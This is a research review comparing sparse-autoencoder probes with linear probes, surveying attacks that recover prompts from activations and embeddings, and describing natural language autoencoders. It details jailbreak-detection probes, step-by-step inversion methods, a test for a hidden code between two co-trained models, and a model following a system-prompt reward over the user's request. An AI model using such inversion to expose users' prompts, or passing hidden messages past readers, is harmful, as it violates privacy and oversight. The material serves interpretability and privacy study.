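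Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and used dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope. For each task, they trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They trained the ordinary probes, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the raw activations.

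The researchers wanted to know whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they are, because some of the many dictionaries would do well by luck.

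With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples. SAE probes gave no average improvement.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, again with no average improvement.
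- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label. This also corrupts the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.
- They tested on a different kind of text from the training data in eight tasks, for example by translating the prompts. The SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression.

In one of the translated tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was inactive on the French phrase. Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions improved the results on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052 but worsened them on a third by 0.077. The main problem was therefore that the relevant latents were too narrow, not that irrelevant ones were included.

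The team obtained similar core results on Llama 3.1 8B. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but their promising early results kept disappearing when they compared them with a strong ordinary method. The sae-probes benchmark, which Chanin found the most reliable, is based on this work.

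### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a closer study of one practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes to do this using the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set of about 4,000 requests included some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. It also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in the text.

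The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text in capital letters. The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on this test. The best single latent could not fit the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the final test, although the team had expected sparse probes to generalise better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

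The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE discards relevant information. Their AUC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new requests. Testing only on familiar data can therefore miss the loss of information that a task needs.

The SAE helped improve the data used for the linear probe. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two classes, the researchers found one that activated on question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as harmless. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without that step, the linear probe might have generalised less well.

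Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and work on other topics, including comparisons between models and models deliberately trained to deceive. They said the probing results alone would not have justified the change. Other teams had also reported poor results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge, and researchers kept finding faults such as absorption and had few convincing successes. Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be good enough for monitoring advanced models with little compute. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs but did not consider them useless, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

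In the discussion that followed, Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected that the experiment doesn't test SAEs as such. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise, because the best rule for detecting harmful requests may depend on many concepts. The DeepMind post also considers this explanation, along with the possibility that "harmful" depends too much on who labels the data. A member of the team replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem fair. The result is strong evidence against using these dictionaries to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about how well they describe the model.

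### Studies in which SAE classifiers did better

Some studies have favoured SAEs, and part of the disagreement comes from their choice of baseline. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic in 2024, described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried to detect requests related to biological weapons, using dictionaries trained on extra biology text. Classifiers on the latents matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations when the test requests were synthetic, but did slightly worse on requests written by people. The largest advantage was on synthetic requests translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations.

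Those classifiers used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the request. This makes sense for latents, because a high value means the latent was active somewhere. The team also max-pooled the raw activations, whose entries have no individual meaning. Each entry's highest value can come from a different token, so the resulting vector may not resemble the activations at any token.

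On a subset of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes limited to the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2% of the time, while max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary last-token methods 19.6% of the time. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when they added a fairer baseline, a probe that learns one direction to weight the tokens and another to score them.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE classifiers detected jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language better than a probe on raw activations. But they summed each latent's activations over the whole text, while the probe used only the last token. The SAE classifier may have done better because it used more of the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement between studies to this difference,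 since the studies also differ in their data, models and choice of latents.

In October 2026, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with a fine-tuned model, whose weights they had trained further to recognise AI-written text (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*). The table gives AUC.

| Detector | Familiar data | New data (COLING) | New data (RAID) |
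| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE latents, original model | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| SAE latents, fine-tuned model | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

The latents generalised well only when they came from the original model, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused much of the drop on new data. A linear probe on the original model's raw activations might have done equally well, but the study did not include one. Dugan and colleagues want a detector that a student or reviewer can question, and they don't claim that latents are more accurate than such a probe. They further trained the SAE on similar texts and kept only latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7, so each decision comes with a list of described latents that contributed to it. With these latents, the AUC on the new COLING data was 0.953.

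### Finding concepts nobody specified

To train a linear probe, a researcher has to name the concept and label examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most valuable when the researcher can't do this because the concept is what they are trying to find. For example, a probe is suited to detecting whether a headline expresses surprise, while an SAE is suited to finding out what makes people click on headlines. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, as long as nobody knew in advance that it was relevant.

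Rajiv Movva, a joint lead author of the position paper, and colleagues had already used this approach on headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole pieces of text, and selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement. A language model's descriptions of these latents served as hypotheses, such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

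Peng and colleagues list further discoveries from sparse dictionaries and closely related methods:

- Researchers at Anthropic gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the second line began. Edits to the model confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.
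- In data that developers use to train models on human preferences, people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.
- The 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion one at using archaic spellings in historical texts.
- Dictionaries for protein models revealed features that predict how well a protein withstands heat.

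A faulty latent does less harm when used to suggest hypotheses than when used as an alarm. A latent for surprise that misses half the surprising headlines may still suggest that surprise predicts engagement. The researcher can then label headlines for surprise without using the latent and test whether those labels predict engagement. The test needs fresh data because, among 16,384 latents unrelated to engagement, about 820 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

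*I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* recounts Anthropic's argument that a dictionary needs training only once per model, and that searching it afterward for anything, including things nobody expected, takes little work. A probe takes much less work to train than a dictionary but can be used to answer only one question.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can clearly help researchers make discoveries, but there is less evidence that they lead to discoveries that simpler methods would miss. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find that in one dataset, AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. A linear probe run over a large collection of other text pointed to punctuation too. They also used SAEs to find labels they suspected were wrong in a well-known grammar dataset, and logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences. Marks notes that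 ordinary semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good competitor to SAEs in an auditing exercise.

Marks thinks features are more useful in a case between the two, where the researcher can name the concept but has no examples that isolate it. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which every doctor is a man. No labelled example separates gender from profession, so the researcher can't train a clean probe for either. But the researcher can read the descriptions of the latents, pick out those about gender and remove them from the classifier. This worked for Marks and colleagues on a dataset of biographies. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which Marks took to mean that the task had been easier than it looked.

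## Recovering the original text from activations

Suppose that, to protect its users' privacy, the company that screens requests deletes the text of each request and keeps only the model's activations. This works only if nobody can recover the prompt from the activations, a process called text inversion.

### Why different prompts give different activations

No method could reliably recover the text if different prompts gave the same activations. Some steps inside a transformer, such as rescaling vectors to a standard size, do turn different vectors into the same one. But a model's input is always a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which allows far fewer possibilities than arbitrary vectors would. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a transformer that starts from random weights gives every prompt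 a different final activation at its last token.

1. Take two different prompts and let *g* be the squared distance between their final activations. With the prompts fixed, *g* depends only on the model's weights, and the prompts collide when *g* = 0.
2. A transformer is built from smooth operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, so *g* is a real-analytic function, one that equals its own power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight *w*, for instance, *g* might be (*w* − 2)², which is zero only at *w* = 2.
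3. *g* is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. An attention head can, for example, copy the first token on which they differ to the last position.
4. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of causing a collision, just as a random *w* has no chance of being exactly 2. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never squeezes a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions either.

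The model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and the result covers all pairs of prompts at once. The full set of activations at any earlier layer must also differ between prompts, since the model computes the final activation from them.

The theorem allows for exceptions. If someone gives two tokens the same embedding (the vector with which a token enters the model), swapping one for the other doesn't change the activations. The proof doesn't cover functions with corners, such as the ReLU. It also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of values to save memory, because rounded weights no longer come from a continuous distribution.

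Rounding the activations can make collisions, where different prompts produce the same activation, unavoidable. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² full-length prompts. Each activation has 768 entries, so at 16 bits per entry there are at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ different vectors. Some prompts must therefore share a final activation, although nearly all prompts of this length are gibberish.

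In practice, collisions seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced none either. But the theorem guarantees only that activations differ, not by how much. After the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart.

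### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

The same team built SIPIT, a recovery algorithm that works because each position in these models can use only the tokens up to that point. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, the activation at the second depends only on the first two, and so on.

In a simple example, the vocabulary has three words, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt is "a b". The attacker has the activation at each position, (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.4), and runs the model on candidate texts to see which ones reproduce those activations.

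| Position | Recorded activation | Candidate text | Candidate's activation | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.8) | a | (0.3, 0.8) | yes |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.8) | b | (0.6, 0.2) | no |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.8) | c | (0.1, 0.5) | no |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.4) | a a | (0.4, 0.7) | no |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.4) | a b | (0.9, 0.4) | yes |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.4) | a c | (0.2, 0.6) | no |

Once the attacker knows the first word is *a*, they only need to try texts that begin with *a*. The search takes at most six checks, three for each position, while there are nine possible two-word prompts. The difference grows quickly with length. For 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SIPIT needs at most 500,000 checks, but there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts.

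SIPIT usually needs far fewer checks than this, because it uses the gradient of the error to decide which token to try next. On GPT-2 it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. It also tolerates errors in the activations, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

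SIPIT requires the activations at every position. It also requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to run the model on each candidate. An attacker might meet both conditions when several machines share the work of running an open model and pass activations between them. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) studies attacks in this kind of setting, on models with up to 70 billion parameters and inputs of up to 4,112 tokens.

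The residual stream at each position starts as that token's own embedding, which makes recovery from every position less surprising. Before the first layer, the attacker could look up each token in a table. SIPIT can also recover the tokens deeper in the model, after every position has received information from earlier ones.

### Gradient-based recovery and its errors

A slower method shows more clearly which words are hard to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked through the prompt one position at a time, using GPT-2's last layer. At each position they started from an arbitrary embedding and adjusted it in small steps until the model's activation came close to the recorded one. The adjusted embedding might not belong to any real token, so they then ran the model on the nearest real tokens in order of distance. They accepted the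 first that reproduced the activation, or the nearest one if none did.

With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. The paper credits the larger pool of candidates, since the right token was usually close to the adjusted embedding even when the method chose the wrong one. But the number of steps also mattered, since doubling it while keeping 2,000 candidates gave about 84%. The 66.9% and 97.5% figures come from different samples. On the same 100 texts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%, while SIPIT recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times as fast.

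The most frequent failures were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that common words like these have embeddings close to many others, so a tiny error can select a neighbour, while the embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are further apart. The researchers suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose, though they did not test this. Their evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks because it consists of counts, and common words would top such a list even if every token were equally hard to recover. Similarly, 417 of the 542 failures involved tokens that begin with a space, but GPT-2 turns most words in running English text into tokens that begin with a space.

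An attacker can tell when the method has failed without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and compare the result with the recorded activation. If the token is right, the squared error is around 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error. If it is wrong, the error jumps at that position and keeps growing because every later activation depends on the wrong token. By the end of the text, the total errors of correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

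### Recovery from a single vector

If the company kept only the activation at the last token, SIPIT could not work through the prompt position by position. The theorem still guarantees that this vector almost surely identifies the prompt, but an attacker would have to test whole prompts against it, out of the 10⁴⁷ possible ones. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

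Earlier research tried to recover passages from their text embeddings, which are also single vectors but come from a separate model. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which uses two trained networks. The first turns the embedding into a guess at the text. The attacker computes the guess's embedding, and the second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to write a better guess. The attacker repeats this correction several times. The attacker needs to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

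Newer results are lower, but they come from different settings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections. Exact recovery ranged from 6% for code snippets with one model to 47% for health questions with another. For GTR-base, which was also a target in 2023, it was only 6% to 15%, so much of the drop probably comes from the texts and settings, and the results don't show that newer embeddings are safer. The health questions may have been easy because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of …".

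*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two later attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN needs only a few leaked embeddings, which it maps into the attacker's own embedding space. Zero2Text needs no training beforehand. It uses a language model to propose sentences, then scores them against the target embedding.

Recovering text from the activation at a single position seems to be much harder for an ordinary language model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained networks to recover 32-token texts from activations in the middle of GPT-2. A network given only the last position's activation got 7.8% of tokens right and recovered no text exactly, while a similar network given the activations at all 32 positions recovered 94% of texts exactly. The networks had different training runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

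Search can beat a trained network on very short prompts. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover prompts from the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The model computes these scores from its last activation, so they can't contain more information about the prompt than that activation does. The attack adjusts a mixture of tokens at every position at once until the model's scores match the target. On TinyStories-33M, a small model, it recovered 79.5% of random sequences of one to ten tokens, compared with 3.9% for a trained network. But on GPT-2, exact recovery fell from 93.7% for five tokens to 0.2% for ten.

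For now, the company would reveal much less by keeping one activation per request than by keeping all of them. But it would be relying on known attacks being weak, since the theorem implies that the information is still there.

### Inputs that give nearly the same activation

A researcher studying the model usually has the prompt already, so they learn nothing new by recovering it. It is more useful to know which other prompts would produce almost the same activation. If those prompts all mention John and have nothing else in common, the activation mainly encodes John.

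Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, built a method around this idea. For an input *q* with activation *f*(*q*), they study the set of all inputs *x* for which

distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*q*) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small threshold that the researcher chooses. Listing this set directly would take far too long, so they train a second network, the decoder, to write inputs that could have produced a given activation. They add noise to the activation so that the decoder writes varied inputs, then run each one through the original model and keep those that fall within the threshold. The researcher reads the kept inputs and looks for what they share.

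Suppose a model counts how often a letter occurs and stores two numbers, the count and the letter's place in the alphabet divided by 1,000. The activation is (3, 0.007) for three *g*'s and (3, 0.003) for three *c*'s. An exact method recovers both the letter and the count, but doesn't show that the activation is mostly about the count. Collecting every input whose activation is within 0.1 of the original does show this, because the set includes three occurrences of any letter.

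Huang and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model should answer 8, the number of times *v* occurs before the bar. In the first layer, an attention block collected the count at the position of the letter after the bar, but inputs with three and four occurrences still gave similar activations. The MLP block then separated these activations, so that only inputs with the right count stayed within the threshold. In the second layer, the model copied the count to the colon. Inputs with similar activations there had the same count, but the letter being counted varied, because the model had mostly dropped that information.

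In a model trained to add three-digit numbers, one attention head treated pairs of tens digits such as 7 and 2, 6 and 3, and 5 and 4 as nearly the same. It did this only for pairs that add up to 9, the one case where a carry from the ones place also affects the hundreds. The method also showed that all the model's mistakes happened because the part that predicts the answer's first digit did not reliably receive the carry from the ones place.

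The team applied InversionView to GPT-2, using sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had used several specially designed experiments to identify 26 attention heads involved in this task. InversionView suggested a different reading for only three of them. For one head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence, every input within the threshold named the same recipient, while the rest of the sentence varied.

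The results depend on the threshold, which the team adjusted until the inputs within it had something coherent in common. A stricter threshold would have kept the letter in the counting example, and a looser one might have lost the count. The distance also treats all directions alike, although later layers may respond strongly to a small difference in one direction and not at all to a large one in another. The decoder can miss whole groups of inputs, which makes the activation seem more specific than it is, so the team used InversionView, with these limits in mind, to form hypotheses. In the counting and addition models, they then replaced activations with those from other inputs to test which components pass information on, and the results matched their account. They have tried the method only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

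### Information present and information used

If an activation contains the whole prompt, recovering the prompt from it doesn't show which parts the model uses. In the sentence about the athlete, SIPIT would recover "managers" as easily as "athlete", although only "athlete" should determine whether the verb is "does" or "do". The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random, so successful recovery isn't evidence that the model has learned anything.

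The theorem does help interpret failures. When a probe can't detect some property of the prompt in the full set of activations, the information is almost surely there, but in a form the probe can't extract. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence about how the model arranges the information.

Bell added random noise to activations, with more noise in some directions than in others, to try to separate the information the model uses from information that merely identifies the prompt. Ideal noise would leave the model's predictions unchanged and prevent an attacker from picking the right prompt out of a large set of candidates. None of the 1,536 combinations of model, layer and type of noise kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time while holding the attacker's success rate to one half or less. The two kinds of information evidently overlap too much for this sort of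 noise to separate them, though other methods might.

Measuring how sensitive the model is to each direction also doesn't reliably show which directions it relies on. For several models, Bell found the 128 directions along which small changes to an activation affect the loss most. Removing all 128 from a middle layer of Mistral 7B barely changed its predictions (a KL divergence of 0.06), while keeping only those 128 ruined them. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2. Bell also estimated the larger models' directions from just 200 texts, and they changed considerably between different halves of the data. Small changes along a direction can affect the loss a lot even when the direction contributes little to a particular prediction, so researchers have to test the specific edit they care about.

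Recovered text can also make a method seem to reveal more about a model than it does. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied tools that use one language model to answer questions about another's activations, such as which currency a country in the prompt uses. They trained a separate network to turn Llama 3.1 8B's activations back into text, then gave the text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. This model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 78% for a tool that read activations from the same layer directly. The tool did better on questions about which sport an athlete plays, with 83% against 76%. A correct answer about the currency may therefore show only that the country's name can be recovered from the activations and that the second model knows the currency. The same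 problem arises when a written explanation of an activation copies the source text.

### Recovering text from SAE latents

A literature search found no direct test of how much of a prompt someone could recover from SAE latents or from activations reconstructed by an SAE. The reconstruction must lose some information, but explained variance doesn't measure whether that information is needed to identify the words in the prompt.

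The nearest evidence comes from *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), in which 76% of latents could be activated by a single token, so the list of active latents at a position should often reveal the token there. The paper also argues that common tokens get their own latents while rarer ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. If so, recovery from latents could return "the" correctly but replace an unusual word with a related one, which is the opposite of how the gradient-based method fails.

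A direct test could use an open model with public dictionaries, such as Gemma 2 2B, and about a thousand prompts that include names, numbers and random strings as well as ordinary prose. The researcher would record the activations at every position and try to recover each prompt from four versions of them:

- the original activations
- the SAE's reconstructions
- the original activations plus random noise of the same length as the SAE's error
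- the list of active latents, without their sizes

The second and third versions together would show whether the SAE loses more of the text than an equally large random error.

Using SIPIT as the recovery method could make the test too easy. An attacker who also has the SAE can run every candidate token through the model and the SAE, and the right token will reproduce the recorded latents exactly. Another token is unlikely to match them all by accident. Even ignoring the latents' sizes, a choice of 64 active latents out of 16,384 can carry about 600 bits, while identifying one of GPT-2's tokens takes fewer than 16. Near-perfect recovery would then show only that different inputs produce latents that differ in some detail, much as the theorem does for activations.

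A trained decoder would be more informative, since it has to learn which latents go with which words. It would need a control for guessing, because a language model can fill in many words from context alone. The researcher could run the decoder on latents from the wrong prompt and count how many words it still gets right. Neither Bell nor Elaasar and Lopes ran such a comparison, so some of the words their networks recovered may have been good guesses. The researcher should also break down the results by type of word. Losing an occasional "the" does little harm, but a dictionary that loses "not" or the digits in a dose of medicine could mislead the researcher about what the prompt said, even while explaining most of the variance.

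## Rebuilding activations from written explanations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces an SAE's latents with ordinary prose, so there are no latents to label afterwards. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. A second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Researchers score the pair by explained variance, as they do with SAEs. Anthropic introduced the method for its Claude models in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related one at about the same time.

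Just as a dictionary can rebuild activations well with latents that match no feature, a description can help rebuild an activation without being true.

### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to understand. The target doesn't change during training. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. It outputs four or five snippets of text, totaling under 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the snippets, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. For the main Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

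A fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when given a mid-model activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text cut off at random points and list the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. They also recorded the target's activation at each cut. Then they fine-tuned the verbalizer to write the list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. At this stage the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

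The verbalizer learns what an explanation looks like from guesses about the text made by another model, Opus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents, which contain no assistant whose thoughts Opus could speculate about.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose it writes four, and the reconstructor's squared errors are 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The average is 0.25, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by regression.

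This reward does not favour readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while explained variance kept rising. The warm start helps keep the text readable, and so does a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. A description in a strange style therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

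By the end of training, explained variance reaches 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine between the original and the reconstruction. If the mean activation has length 0.5, always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.75. A cosine of 0.85 gives an error of 0.30 and an explained variance of 0.6, while a cosine of 0.925 gives an explained variance of 0.8. The scaling also means that a description doesn't have to include the activation's original size.

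Explained variance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so reaching these scores takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. After training, reading one activation requires generating about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

### Hidden codes, copying and agreement with latents

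A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered explained variance substantially. Those edits also remove content, so this larger drop is weak evidence of a code.

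The verbalizer could also copy the text that produced the activation, since the reconstructor could then run that text through its layers to rebuild the activation. Some explanations quoted sentences from the source word for word, but copying did not dominate. Much of the training used texts longer than the 500-token limit, so the verbalizer could not have copied them whole.

Descriptions generally agreed well with the SAE latents active on the same token. The comparison is rough because a description is often more specific than any latent. For example, a latent for Korean history is compatible with the description "a Korean king of the sixteenth century", but it is not evidence of the century.

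To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, the team had a grader use them to recover known facts about the text or the model's behaviour. Scores rose with explained variance on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tasks. The tests are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they can't show that anyone needs one. Writing quality declined steadily over the same period.

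### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude plans the rhyme "rabbit" in advance for this couplet. At the line break, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.

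Write Δ for the edited reconstruction minus the unedited one, and *h* for the model's original activation. They replaced *h* at that one token with

*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. Because they added the difference to the original activation, whatever the reconstructor had failed to capture stayed in place, much as it does when researchers edit a latent and keep the reconstruction error.

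At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The steering succeeded about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" were about equally common, and some of the other completions were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the weak result on Opus 4.6.

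The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have promoted that word without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, although the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description at a single token of the system prompt to describe a penalty for even numbers instead. The resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did, even though the edit did not ask for an odd number. The model's tendency to give even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

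### False details in useful descriptions

One description of the carrot couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Readers can easily catch this kind of confabulation by checking the source text, but Anthropic warns that false claims about the model's reasoning could arise in the same way and would be harder to catch. It advises users to read NLA descriptions for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods.

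That advice comes from an experiment on the Opus 4.6 NLA, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and checked each against the source. Broad themes were right more often than names, and names more often than details such as quotations. For example, a description generated from a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

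Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though training should gradually favour true claims if they are more useful to the reconstructor.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Its judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled each claim in the NLAs' descriptions as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported, meaning that the text neither states nor implies it. Contradicted and unsupported claims together made up 76% of claims for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B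 and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description referred to a real name but gave three different wrong ones.

Although most of their claims lacked support, the descriptions carried a lot of information, and not only about the text's topic. A judge that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. A correct theme may be enough for that, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of sources that differ only in the relevant fact, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared how likely the judge was to answer correctly when given the right description and when given the other source's. After the warm start, the right description typically made the correct answer two to three times as likely. After a few hundred training steps, it made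 the correct answer three to eleven times as likely.

An unsupported claim can still be true of the activation. If the model has inferred something that the text only hints at, a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported. The figures above 75% therefore don't measure how often claims about the model's internal state are wrong. But such inferences can't explain the three invented surnames, and the figures don't show which unsupported claims describe real inferences.

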